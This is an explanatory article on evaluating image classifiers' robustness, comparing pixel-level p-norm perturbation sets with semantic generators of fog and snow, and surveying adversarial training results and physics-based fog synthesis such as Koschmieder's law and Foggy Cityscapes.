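# Semantic generative models of natural image variation for robustness evaluation

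## Robustness tests, perturbation sets and image generators

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that assigns a label such as "stop sign" or "panda" to a picture. Robustness evaluation measures how well the classifier performs when the picture changes in ways that should not affect the label: weaker light, fog, rain, a noisy sensor. Testers can photograph such conditions, but they can rarely photograph the same street in sunshine and in a blizzard with everything else unchanged. A semantic generative model of natural image variation takes one photograph and a few numbers and generates the same scene with, say, thicker fog. "Semantic" means that the numbers control something a person can name, whereas much earlier work on robustness adjusted the values of individual pixels.

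Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a road sign taken on a clear day, and the photograph is then altered in two ways. In one copy, added noise makes each pixel very slightly brighter or darker, in a pattern computed against this particular classifier. A person sees no difference, but the classifier now outputs the wrong label. In the other copy, snow covers much of the frame and the colours have faded. The picture looks quite different, but any driver would still recognise the sign. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) compared these two kinds of change and argued that training methods built against the noise do not give comparable protection against the snow.

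Any test needs a rule for which changed images count. For both copies the rule can take the same mathematical form.

### Images as lists of numbers

A grey image is a list of brightness values, one per pixel, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. We write x for the list and d for its length. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lays out the standard set-up in full. The network turns x into one probability per class, and the classifier f returns the class with the highest probability.

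The loss ℓ(x, y; w) measures how badly a network with weights w does on image x when the correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Ordinary training adjusts w to lower the average loss over many labelled images.

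The perturbation set S(x) holds every changed version of x that should receive the same label as x. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, define it informally, as the examples that count as equivalent to x, and the informality is hard to avoid, since equivalence here rests on human judgement. Researchers have mostly replaced that judgement with a distance. Suppose an image has only three pixels, x = (0.5, 0.6, 0.3), and a changed version is (0.6, 0.4, 0.5). The difference is (0.1, −0.2, 0.2), and there are several ways to express its size as one number:

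- The 1-norm adds up the sizes of the changes: 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5.
- The 2-norm is ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3.
- The infinity-norm is the largest single change: 0.2.

The p-norms all come from one formula, ‖v‖ₚ = (Σ|vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with the infinity-norm as the limit as p goes to infinity. The p-norm ball around x with radius ε is the set of all images whose difference from x has p-norm at most ε. With ε = 0.2, the changed three-pixel image lies inside the infinity-norm ball but outside the 2-norm ball, so the choice of norm changes which images the test covers. Carlini and Wagner used the 2-norm, the infinity-norm and a count of altered pixels because most earlier studies had used one of these three, and they acknowledged that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly.

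### One scheme for noise and for snow

The snowy copy lies far outside any ball small enough to keep noise invisible. To describe it, Robey and colleagues use a generator: a function G(x, δ) that takes the original image x and a nuisance parameter δ and returns x under changed conditions. "Nuisance" is the computer-vision term for variation that has no bearing on the label. The allowed values of δ form the nuisance space Δ. As δ runs through Δ, the generator traces out a set of images,

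B(x) = {G(x, δ) : δ ∈ Δ}.

If δ is a single number for the amount of snow, B(x) is a curve through the 150,528-dimensional space of images, starting near the clear photograph and ending at an image of a blizzard. Some generators need no learning. Rotation, for example, has one parameter, the angle. For handwritten digits on a black background, Robey and colleagues give a generator that repaints every nearly black pixel in a new colour. Its three parameters are the red, green and blue values of that colour.

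Now let the generator be plain addition, G(x, δ) = x + δ, where δ is a list as long as the image itself, and let Δ contain every δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. Then

B(x) = {x + δ : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε},

which is the p-norm ball. Pixel noise and snowfall are therefore two cases of one scheme. The noise case has 150,528 free numbers under a tight bound. The snow case may have one free number, and that number can move thousands of pixels a long way, though only together and only in the pattern that G allows.

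B(x) is a perturbation set only if every image in it keeps the label of x. Robey and colleagues allow rotation by any angle, which would turn a handwritten 6 into a 9, and enough snow would hide a road sign. The method doesn't rule out such label changes, so whoever chooses Δ has to prevent them.

Rotation has an exact formula, but Robey and colleagues wrote that no analytic model exists for changes of weather, so they learned G from images. Physical models of fog are at least a partial exception to their claim. In a learned generator, a latent code z is a list of numbers, usually far shorter than the image, from which the network builds its output. An autoencoder pairs an encoder, which compresses an image into a latent code, with a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The discriminator learns to tell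 generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images a little at a time, so it can start from pure noise and produce a new image, often guided by a text description.

With a learned generator g, the latent code takes over the role of δ. Wong and Kolter define their set as

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

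The perturbation set is again a norm ball, but it is now centered on a point in latent space. A small change to the latent code can brighten half of a room in the image.

### Average, worst case and severity

A classifier can be scored on a perturbation set in several ways. Average accuracy is the fraction of generated images that the classifier labels correctly when δ is drawn at random. Worst-case accuracy is the fraction of photographs for which the classifier labels every member of the photograph's perturbation set correctly. One can also increase the severity of a single condition and record accuracy at each level.

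Suppose a classifier is tested on 100 photographs of signs, each at five increasing levels of snow, and classifies 96, 94, 90, 78 and 52 of them correctly. Its average accuracy is 82%. Its worst-case accuracy is the share of photographs it classifies correctly at every level. This is 52% if every photograph that fails at one level also fails at all heavier ones, and lower if some photographs fail in moderate snow but are classified correctly in the heaviest. The five separate accuracies are more informative than either summary because they show that the largest drop occurs between the fourth and fifth levels.

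A network's average accuracy on perturbed images can be much higher than its worst-case accuracy. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Changes roughly one-sixteenth that size, computed to make the network misclassify the digits, reduced accuracy to zero.

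Worst-case accuracy is also harder to measure, because nobody can try every member of the set. Researchers instead estimate it with an attack, a procedure that searches for high-loss images, so the resulting robust accuracy is only an upper bound. Carlini and Wagner showed how loose this bound can be. Their attacks succeeded on 100% of images against networks trained with a defence called defensive distillation, where earlier attacks had succeeded on only 0.5%.

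One reason to score robustness to weather by average performance is that fog density isn't chosen adversarially. But computing the average requires knowing how often each density occurs, and a good average can hide failures in rare, dangerous conditions. Worst-case performance requires only a boundary for Δ, not frequencies, but it depends heavily on where that boundary is set. A severity curve requires neither, but it isn't a single number. There are also scores between the average and the worst case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) has a chapter on learning methods that balance the two.

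The worst case also serves as a training target. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem, which in the notation of generators reads

min over w of E[ max over δ ∈ Δ of ℓ(G(x, δ), y; w) ],

where E is the average over labelled images (x, y). The inner maximum is the attack: for the current network, find the δ that hurts most. Mądry and colleagues, who worked with G(x, δ) = x + δ and the infinity-norm, approximated it by taking repeated small steps that raise the loss and pulling the image back into the ball whenever it strayed outside. The outer minimum then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the images the attack found, and the two steps alternate throughout training. Their networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits under their strongest attacks, and 46%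 on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection. Robey and colleagues kept the formula and put a weather generator in the place of addition.

### Where these tests came from

The pixel-noise line of research began with Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial examples" in 2013. They searched for the smallest change, in the 2-norm, that makes a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class while all pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Many of the resulting images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, switched to the infinity-norm and proposed an explanation for why such small changes work. If a unit multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the average size of a weight is m, then shifting every input by ε in the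 direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. The effect therefore grows with n, even though no input changes by more than ε. In their best-known example, a shift of 0.007 per value changed a network's label for an image of a panda. The min-max formula of 2017 gave this research its standard form, and the work continues. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines these perturbations by a small norm of the difference between the original and perturbed images.

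*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) measures average-case robustness. It applies 15 types of corruption to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 object classes. The types fall into four families: noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts. Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corruptions in all. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, is a fixed, publicly downloadable set of images made without adversarial attacks. The weather family consists of snow, frost, fog and brightness. The fog comes from a procedure that generates a new random cloud pattern for each photograph.

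Hendrycks and Dietterich score a network on one corruption type by adding up its error rates at the five severity levels and dividing by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The average over all 15 types is the mean corruption error, which is set to 100 for AlexNet. ResNet-50, a much stronger network, scored 76.7 overall and 66 on fog. Much of this gain came from ResNet-50's lower error rate on clean photographs (23.9% against 43.5%). When they subtracted each network's clean error rate from its error rates on corrupted images, ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet.

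Their definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by its approximate real-world frequency, but the score counts all five severity levels equally, as if the thickest fog were as common as the thinnest. The score is therefore an average over the benchmark rather than over real-world conditions. The designers chose the setting for each level, and level 3 fog and level 3 blur have no common unit.

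Semantic generators arrived at about the same time, from computer graphics and from software testing. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, proposed "parametric norm-balls", which bound changes to the lighting and shape of a three-dimensional scene instead of changes to its pixels. They wrote a renderer that computes how each pixel responds to each lighting parameter, so an attack could calculate how changes in lighting would affect the classifier's loss. Relighting a T-shirt made a classifier rank "miniskirt" first. Even when the largest pixel change reached about 0.82 on the 0-to-1 scale, the relit images looked more realistic than images that a pixel attack had altered by the same amount. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019) used a learned generator to alter single nameable attributes of a picture until a gender classifier failed.

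In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used a GAN with autoencoders to turn sunny driving footage into scenes of heavy snow and hard rain. Their encoders map sunny and snowy frames into one shared space of latent codes, so the system can encode a sunny frame and decode it as a snowy one. They then compared the steering angles that three driving networks predicted for the original frame and for its snowy or rainy version. The two angles should agree within a tolerance because the road is the same in both frames, but they differed by more than that thousands of times.

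Zhang and colleagues criticized an earlier tool, DeepTest, for imitating rain by drawing lines across the picture. When a network fails on such an image, the tester cannot tell whether the network or the unrealistic rain caused the failure. Their evidence that DeepRoad's pictures are better comes largely from comparing them by eye with frames from YouTube videos, so the same doubt applies to some of the thousands of failures they report.

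## What a p-norm ball contains and what it leaves out

Apart from the clear photograph itself, a p-norm ball and a fog curve around the same picture share only the very faintest haze. A calculation with the simplest possible fog shows why. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but suppose that it veils every pixel equally. Let t be the transmission, the fraction of an object's light that reaches the camera, and let the fog itself have brightness 0.9. Each value x in the image then becomes

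G(x, t) = t·x + (1 − t)·0.9.

The image is clear at t = 1 and a uniform pale grey at t = 0. A pixel with brightness x changes by (1 − t)(0.9 − x), so dark pixels change most and pixels with brightness 0.9 do not change.

### Uniform fog in pixel distance

In a 224 by 224 colour image where every value is 0.4, light fog with t = 0.8 raises each value to 0.5. The infinity-norm of this change is 0.1, and the 2-norm is 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. Researchers who train ImageNet classifiers against 2-norm noise often use a radius of about 3, so the fog moves the image about thirteen times that distance. Fog takes this image outside the ball once t falls below about 0.985.

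The result is nearly the same for the infinity-norm. A common radius on ImageNet is 4/255, or about 0.016. Fog changes a black pixel by 0.9(1 − t), which exceeds this radius once t drops below about 0.983, and one such pixel puts the whole image outside the ball. Either ball therefore contains the foggy image only if the fog blocks less than 2% of the light.

Most of what the ball contains looks like static. The infinity-norm ball contains 2^150,528 patterns, a number with more than 45,000 digits, even counting only those that move every value up or down by the full 4/255. The 2-norm ball of radius 3 also allows concentrated changes, such as turning three black pixels white. That changes nine values by 1 each, which uses the whole radius because √9 = 3.

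The fog curve has no volume in the space of images, and noise drawn at random from the ball has zero probability of landing on it. Testing on either the curve or the ball therefore gives no guarantee about the other.

Robey and colleagues wrote that additive, norm-bounded noise cannot model weather. Strictly speaking, fog is additive, since the foggy image equals x + δ with δ = (1 − t)(0.9 − x), but the norm bound excludes it.

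Measurements on benchmark images agree with the calculation. CIFAR-10-C applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to CIFAR-10 photographs, which have only 3,072 values each. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) found that the benchmark's fog corruption moves an image by an average 2-norm of 2.81 at the lightest level and 10.20 at the heaviest. The training radius that worked best in their experiments was 0.1. They also found that pixel distance is a poor guide to difficulty. Brightness changes move images about as far as fog does, from 2.26 to 12.95, but reduce accuracy much less. For elastic distortion, which warps the picture, the average distance falls from 7.37 to 4.76 as severity rises.

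### Enlarging the ball

An infinity-norm ball large enough to include thick fog also contains a uniform grey image, with 0.5 at every pixel. In thick fog with t = 0.4, a black pixel moves by 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the ball would need a radius of at least 0.54. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so none is more than 0.5 away from grey, and a ball of radius 0.5 around any photograph already contains the grey image.

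The balls around a stop sign and a panda both contain the grey image. A classifier gives that image one label, so it must be wrong somewhere in at least one of the two balls. On a test set with 1,000 equally common classes, no classifier could have a worst-case accuracy above 0.1%. A photograph with a black pixel needs a ball this large once t falls below about 0.44.

Fog curves do not collide in this way, because the formula can be inverted whenever t is above zero. Two different photographs therefore still differ under the same fog, and their curves can meet before t = 0 only if one photograph is a fogged version of the other. All the curves end in the same pale image at t = 0, so the nuisance space has to stop before that point. In practice it has to stop well before, because camera noise and rounding to 256 brightness levels erase faint differences between photographs before t reaches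 zero.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give a more general argument that applies to any measure of distance. They call a distance aligned with human labels around an image x if every image of x's class is closer to x than any image of another class. Let ε* be the distance from x to the nearest image that people would put in a different class. If the distance isn't aligned around x, some image of x's own class lies further out than ε*. A ball with radius up to ε* misses that image, so the classifier may still get it wrong. A larger ball includes an image that people label differently, and a classifier that is "robust" on this ball has to mislabel it. They call this error an invariance adversarial example, because the classifier's output stays the same even though the picture now shows something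 else.

"Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations" proves that constructing an aligned distance to replace the p-norm is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Given such a distance and one labelled example of each class, anyone could label a new image correctly by finding the nearest example. A semantic generator avoids this difficulty by restricting the shape of the set, as long as the range of allowed variation, Δ, ends before the image's true label changes.

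The problem appears well below the radius of 0.5 in the grey-image argument. Tramèr and colleagues tried to turn handwritten digits into other digits without changing any pixel by more than 0.3 or 0.4. They used a program and also edited images by hand in an editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attempt succeeded if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new digit. At 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of images and the hand edits on 26%. At 0.4, the success rates were 37% and 88%.

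One of the tested networks was mathematically proven to keep the original label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. Its output matched the human labels on 63% of the program's images at that radius and 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof was correct, but the ball included images that had been changed into different digits, for which the original label was wrong.

Photographs have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues replace the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with a 2-norm of 19. They also replace a hermit crab with a strawberry, with a 2-norm of 22. Light fog (t = 0.8) changed the uniform image above by 39. If the same fog changes the goldfinch photograph by a similar amount, a 2-norm ball around that photograph large enough to contain the foggy version also contains the pineapple version.

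### Whether p-norm training helps in bad weather

A classifier trained on perturbations from a small p-norm ball might still do better in fog, even though the ball contains almost no foggy images. The main experiments on this question date from 2019 to 2023. Their comparisons between training methods are more useful than their absolute accuracies, which are now outdated.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compared several training methods on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, averaged over the five severity levels. AutoAugment trains on a learned mixture of ordinary image transformations, from which Yin and colleagues removed brightness and contrast changes.

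| Condition | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Snow | 85.1 | 82.6 | 89.4 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | 96.4 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 78.3 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy by 15 points on shot noise and lowered it by 17 on fog. Some of the loss on fog reflects lower accuracy overall, since the adversarially trained network was also nine points worse on clean images. From clean images to foggy ones, accuracy fell by about 6 points for the ordinary network and about 15 for the adversarially trained one. Snow shows the opposite pattern, with drops of about 11 and 5 points respectively, so the table doesn't support a single conclusion about weather.

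Yin and colleagues explain the fog result by spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that vary slowly across the frame (low frequency) to fine ones that vary from pixel to pixel (high frequency). Fog mostly changes the low frequencies, while noise changes the high frequencies much more than fog does. Yin and colleagues added single wave patterns of equal 2-norm to test images. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made the network much less sensitive to fine patterns and somewhat more sensitive to the broadest ones. This suggests the network had learned to ignore fine detail and rely on the broad structure that fog disturbs.

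A follow-up experiment by Yin and colleagues showed that the explanation is incomplete. They trained a network on random noise with the same average frequency content as fog. Accuracy in fog fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the lightest level and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the heaviest, although it should have risen if frequency were all that mattered. They suggest that low frequencies carry so much of a natural image's content that a network cannot easily learn to ignore them.

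The size of the ball matters too. Kireev and colleagues pointed out that earlier studies had tested published networks without adjusting the training radius. Across all of CIFAR-10-C, their ordinary network classified 74.5% of images correctly. Training with an infinity-norm radius of 8/255, the usual choice, gave 73.8%, while a radius of 1/255 gave 82.7%. So a very small ball helped with corruptions that lie far outside it. But accuracy on fog and on contrast fell even with the radius tuned for the best overall result. It makes sense that the two fell together, because uniform fog multiplies every brightness difference in the image by t, which lowers contrast.

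The overall gain was also much smaller on larger photographs. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, corruption accuracy rose from 47.5% to 48.4% at best. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of ordinary image transformations and involves no attack, reached 52.3%.

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, tested classifiers on image changes made with the generator of BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet. The generator's early layers control coarse properties such as an object's shape, and its late layers control texture and fine detail. The researchers altered the values inside the generator by gradually larger amounts until a classifier output a wrong label chosen in advance. A person checked that the picture still showed the original class. A classifier is more robust if it takes a larger alteration to produce the wrong label.

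Dunn and colleagues measured the average size of the change to a generator's layers that made each classifier fail. When they changed only the last six layers, an ordinary ResNet-50 failed at 7.4, and two ResNet-50s with p-norm training failed at 102 and 141. When they changed only the first six, which control coarse features, the ordinary network failed at 89 and the other two at 29 and 33. When they changed all layers, the ordinary network failed at 4.2 and the p-norm-trained networks at 35 and 36. EfficientNet-B4, a more accurate network without p-norm training, also failed at 36. Dunn and colleagues call p-norm training counterproductive, but their results support this only for coarse changes. No layer corresponds specifically to fog, so the results are only indirectly relevant to weather.

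P-norm training looks better when the weather effects are chosen adversarially. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built attacks that search for the most damaging cloud pattern or snowflakes. They scored classifiers on six attacks not used in training, including fog and snow. A score of 100 means a classifier does as well as a network trained against that attack. An ordinary network averaged 14.0. Training on infinity-norm balls raised the average to 42.3 at a radius of 4/255, but only to 31.8 at 32/255. The best network trained on 2-norm balls scored 50.7. These averages include distortions unrelated to weather, so they don't isolate the effect on fog.

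In the 2023 revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues tested a wide range of networks on full ImageNet and reported the benchmark's snow results separately. Under the snow attack, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 0.1% of images correctly, compared with 15.6% for one trained with an infinity-norm radius of 8/255. The second network was less accurate on clean photographs, at 54.5% compared with 76.1% for the ordinary one. ConvNeXt, a newer design, reached 30.2% under the snow attack with p-norm training at 4/255.

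Large-scale pretraining helped less against snow than against other attacks. DINOv2, a large vision network pretrained without labels, classified 14.2% of images correctly under the snow attack but averaged 27.7% across all eight attacks in the benchmark, compared with 22.3% for ConvNeXt. All the networks compared date from 2023 or earlier.

The number of free parameters may explain why p-norm training helps against adversarial snow but hurts in ordinary fog. The snow attack sets the intensity of individual flakes, so it can make many small adjustments, much like an attack on pixels. Benchmark fog covers the whole picture in a pale haze and isn't tuned to the classifier. This explanation is still a guess, because none of these experiments varied the number of parameters while holding the type of weather fixed.

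### What p-norm balls do well

A norm and a radius fully specify the p-norm ball around an image, so two laboratories that report robust accuracy on ImageNet for the infinity-norm and a radius of 4/255 have tested the same set of images, even if one used a stronger attack. A learned fog generator instead defines a set that depends on the training images, the network and the training run. Kaufmann and colleagues avoided learned generators in their benchmark because attacks that use them are often hard to bound and prone to instability.

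A generator's approximation error is the distance from a real changed image to the closest image the generator can produce. The ball also has no such error, because adding a perturbation to the original reproduces every change within the radius exactly. A proof about the ball therefore covers every image within that radius of the original. The problem with the certified digit network came from the choice of radius, and a smaller one would have avoided most of it.

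The ball is also the natural model of an attacker who can edit the image file. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers. No setting of a fog generator produces such an alteration, so a classifier could pass every fog test and still be easy to fool in this way. The ball represents only part of the threat, because such an attacker may also make larger or differently shaped changes. With a camera on a car, by contrast, an attacker would usually need access to the system to change individual pixels.

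The choice therefore depends on which changes the classifier will encounter. A small p-norm ball is a sensible starting point for testing an upload filter, but it leaves out nearly all the changes that matter for a car driving in fog. A system exposed to both small perturbations and fog could pass a separate test for each and still fail on a foggy image with a little added noise.

### A semantic change plus bounded noise

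A combined set covers such images. If the generator makes the semantic change and an attacker then adds noise η, the set is

S(x) = {G(x, δ) + η : δ ∈ Δ, ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε}.

For uniform fog, this is a tube around the fog curve, with a small ball at every density. The tube can also compensate for small flaws in the generator, because it contains the real foggy photograph if the closest generated image differs from it by at most ε at every pixel. However, a learned weather generator may well be off by much more than a few brightness levels out of 255.

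The order of the two steps matters. If the noise comes before the fog, the result is

t(x + η) + (1 − t)·0.9 = G(x, t) + t·η,

so fog with t = 0.4 shrinks noise of 8/255 to 3.2/255. Noise before the fog resembles a pattern painted on the sign, which the fog partly hides. Noise after the fog resembles an edit to the finished file.

In *Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations*, Tsai, Hsiung and colleagues (2021) built such sets for CIFAR-10 from five semantic changes and infinity-norm noise of up to 8/255. Hue could take any value on the colour wheel, and rotation could go up to 10 degrees either way. Saturation and contrast could each change by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, and brightness could shift by up to 0.2. Their attack applies the stepwise search of Mądry and colleagues to each parameter and also looks for the most damaging order of changes.

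The set includes some fog, although fog is not on the list. Uniform fog with transmission t multiplies each value by t and adds 0.9(1 − t), which is a contrast change followed by a brightness shift. At t = 0.8, the contrast factor is 0.8 and the shift is 0.18, both within the allowed ranges. The set contains uniform fog down to a transmission of about 0.78. For an image with a black pixel, the infinity-norm ball of radius 8/255 contains it only down to about 0.965.

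Training on infinity-norm balls again lowered accuracy on changes that affect the whole picture. A ResNet-50 trained this way classified 25.1% of images correctly under the five semantic changes in their most damaging order, compared with 47.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With the pixel noise added as well, the p-norm-trained network did better, classifying 16.1% correctly compared with 0.1% for the ordinary one.

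Tsai and colleagues then started from a p-norm-trained network and trained it further on the combined changes. Its accuracy was 64.0% on the semantic changes and 45.5% with noise included. On clean images it was 84.7%, about ten points below that of the ordinary ResNet-50. Since the test used the same six types of change as the training, these results show that one network can learn to handle semantic changes and noise together, but not how well it would handle a change outside the set, such as fog that thickens with distance.

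## Generators written from physics: fog, rain and lighting

The uniform fog in the earlier calculations would be about right for a photograph of a distant wall, where every point is roughly the same distance from the camera. In a street, one pixel may show a parked car 10 metres away and the next pixel a church 200 metres away, and fog hides the church far more. A generator of street fog therefore needs the distance r for every pixel. Given those distances, it can compute the fog with a short formula and needs no training images.

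### Koschmieder's law

Fog consists of water droplets that deflect light. When light from an object passes through a thin slice of fog of thickness dr on its way to the camera, the droplets deflect a fraction β·dr of it out of the line of sight. The attenuation coefficient β measures how dense the fog is. At β = 0.01 per metre, one metre of fog removes about 1% of the light.

The slice also adds light, because its droplets deflect some daylight towards the camera. When a camera points into fog so deep that no object shows through, it records a constant pale brightness A, the atmospheric light. Along such a line of sight each slice removes βA·dr, and since the brightness stays at A, the slice must add the same amount. If I is the brightness after a distance r, then

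dI/dr = β(A − I), with I = J at r = 0,

where J is the object's brightness in clear air. The gap between A and I shrinks by the same proportion in every metre, so A − I = (A − J)·exp(−βr). Rearranging gives

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βr).

This is Koschmieder's law, which the meteorologist Harald Koschmieder published in 1924. The first term is the object's light, dimmed by the transmission t, and A·(1 − t) is the light that the fog adds. If r is the same at every pixel and A = 0.9, the law reduces to the uniform fog used earlier.

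Subtracting A from both sides gives I − A = t·(J − A), so fog multiplies the contrast between an object and the fog behind it by t. Meteorologists define visibility V as the distance at which t has fallen to 5%. Setting exp(−βV) = 1/20 gives

V = ln(20)/β ≈ 3/β.

By definition fog has a visibility below 1 kilometre, which means a β of at least about 0.003 per metre.

The law assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere and that A is the same in every direction. Real fog is patchy, and at night each street lamp brightens the fog around it. The law also describes amounts of light, whereas most image files store brightness on a nonlinear scale (gamma encoding). For a pixel stored as 0.2, with A stored as 0.9 and t = 0.5, mixing the stored values gives 0.55. Converting them to amounts of light before mixing, with a typical exponent of 2.2, and then converting the result back gives 0.67. A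 generator that skips the conversion therefore makes the fog look thinner than its β implies.

### Depth maps and Foggy Cityscapes

A depth map records the distance to the surface at each pixel. If every distance is 20% too long, βr is 20% too large everywhere, so the picture correctly shows fog with a β 20% higher, and only the severity label is wrong. Uneven errors visibly distort the picture. If the map merges a nearby signpost with the hills behind it, the signpost fades along with the hills. If it misplaces the outline of a car, a rim of clear air appears around the car, and a classifier that fails on the picture may be reacting to the rim rather than the fog.

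An error in r matters most near r = 1/β, about a third of the visibility, because closer objects have little fog in front of them and more distant ones have largely disappeared. Even there, a 10% error in distance changes t by only about 0.04. With A = 0.9, this shifts a black pixel by about 9 brightness levels out of 255, slightly more than the 8/255 limit used in many pixel attacks on small images.

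Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, applied the law to Cityscapes, a collection of clear-weather street photographs in which annotators labelled every pixel as road, person, car and so on. The labels remain valid for the foggy copies because adding fog doesn't move any objects. Cityscapes was recorded with a stereo camera, which takes two pictures side by side. Nearer objects shift more between the two pictures, so depth can be calculated from the shift. The resulting depth maps have large holes, and their errors grow with the square of the distance. An error in matching the two pictures that misplaces an object at 20 metres by half a metre would misplace one at 100 metres by about 12 metres.

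To repair the maps, Sakaridis and colleagues discarded depths wherever the matched pixels differed too much in colour. They divided each photograph into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and assumed that each patch shows a roughly flat piece of the scene. Where at least 60% of a patch had valid depth, they fitted a plane to it. They gave each remaining patch the plane of a nearby patch of similar colour. They then converted depth, which is measured straight ahead from the camera, into distance along the line of sight, which is 15% longer for a point 30 degrees to the side. Finally, they smoothed the transmission with a filter that preserves the edges in the photograph.

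Synthetic fog did not look much like real fog on sunny photographs because it left their sharp shadows and strong contrast in place. Even a perfect depth map would not fix this, because Koschmieder's law only describes what happens to light between the object and the camera. J comes from the clear photograph, where the object is lit by direct sunlight that would hardly reach it in real fog. The automatic estimate of A also sometimes failed because it used a pixel outside the sky. Only 550 of the 3,475 finely annotated photographs had both an overcast sky and a correctly chosen sky pixel. Sakaridis and colleagues used these as their high-quality set and added fog to another 20,000 photographs without any selection.

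They generated every image at five values of β. The transmissions in the table follow from the law.

| β (per metre) | Visibility | t at 20 m | t at 50 m | t at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 0.03 | 100 m | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 0.06 | 50 m | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

Sakaridis and colleagues used the images mainly for training. For testing, they collected 101 photographs of real foggy roads, half taken with a phone around Zurich and half from the web. The task was semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. The score is the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes. A network trained on clear photographs scored 34.9% in real fog, and further training on 498 synthetic foggy images with β = 0.01 raised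 this to 37.8%. With a cruder depth map, which filled each hole with the nearest valid value and omitted the final filter, the score was 36.2%. More than half of the gain therefore came from treating depth carefully, although differences of one or two points on 101 images are not very reliable.

A stronger network improved from 44.3% to 46.3% in the same way, and to 49.7% when the training set also included the 20,000 unselected images, labeled with a network's predictions on the clear versions. For object detection, the average precision for cars rose from 30.5% to 35.3% after training in the thinnest fog, but for people it stayed at 10.3%. On synthetic test images, networks trained at one fog density did well in any thinner fog and got worse in thicker fog. These gains show that synthetic fog is useful for training, but not that it predicts where a network will fail in real fog.

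Removing fog is harder than adding it because solving the law for J means dividing by t, which multiplies any camera noise by twenty at the limit of visibility. Sakaridis and colleagues tried three defogging methods before segmentation, and none clearly improved on segmenting the foggy images directly.

Rendering the whole scene by computer avoids depth errors, because the exact distance to every point is available. Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019) created 25,000 foggy street scenes this way in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*. Training on these scenes outperformed earlier methods in real fog around Zurich, and adding the previously used data improved the results further. Perhaps the two kinds of data complement each other, since one has exact depth and the other has real streets.

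### Fog that ignores distance

Hendrycks and Dietterich generated the fog in ImageNet-C with the diamond-square algorithm, a graphics method for random clouds and landscapes. The algorithm starts with random values at the corners of a square. It sets each midpoint to the average of its neighbours plus a random amount, then repeats this on progressively smaller squares, adding smaller random amounts each time. Because the method uses no depth map, the resulting cloud covers the picture regardless of its content, and a dog's nose can be foggier than the mountains behind it. None of the five severity levels corresponds to a visibility in metres.

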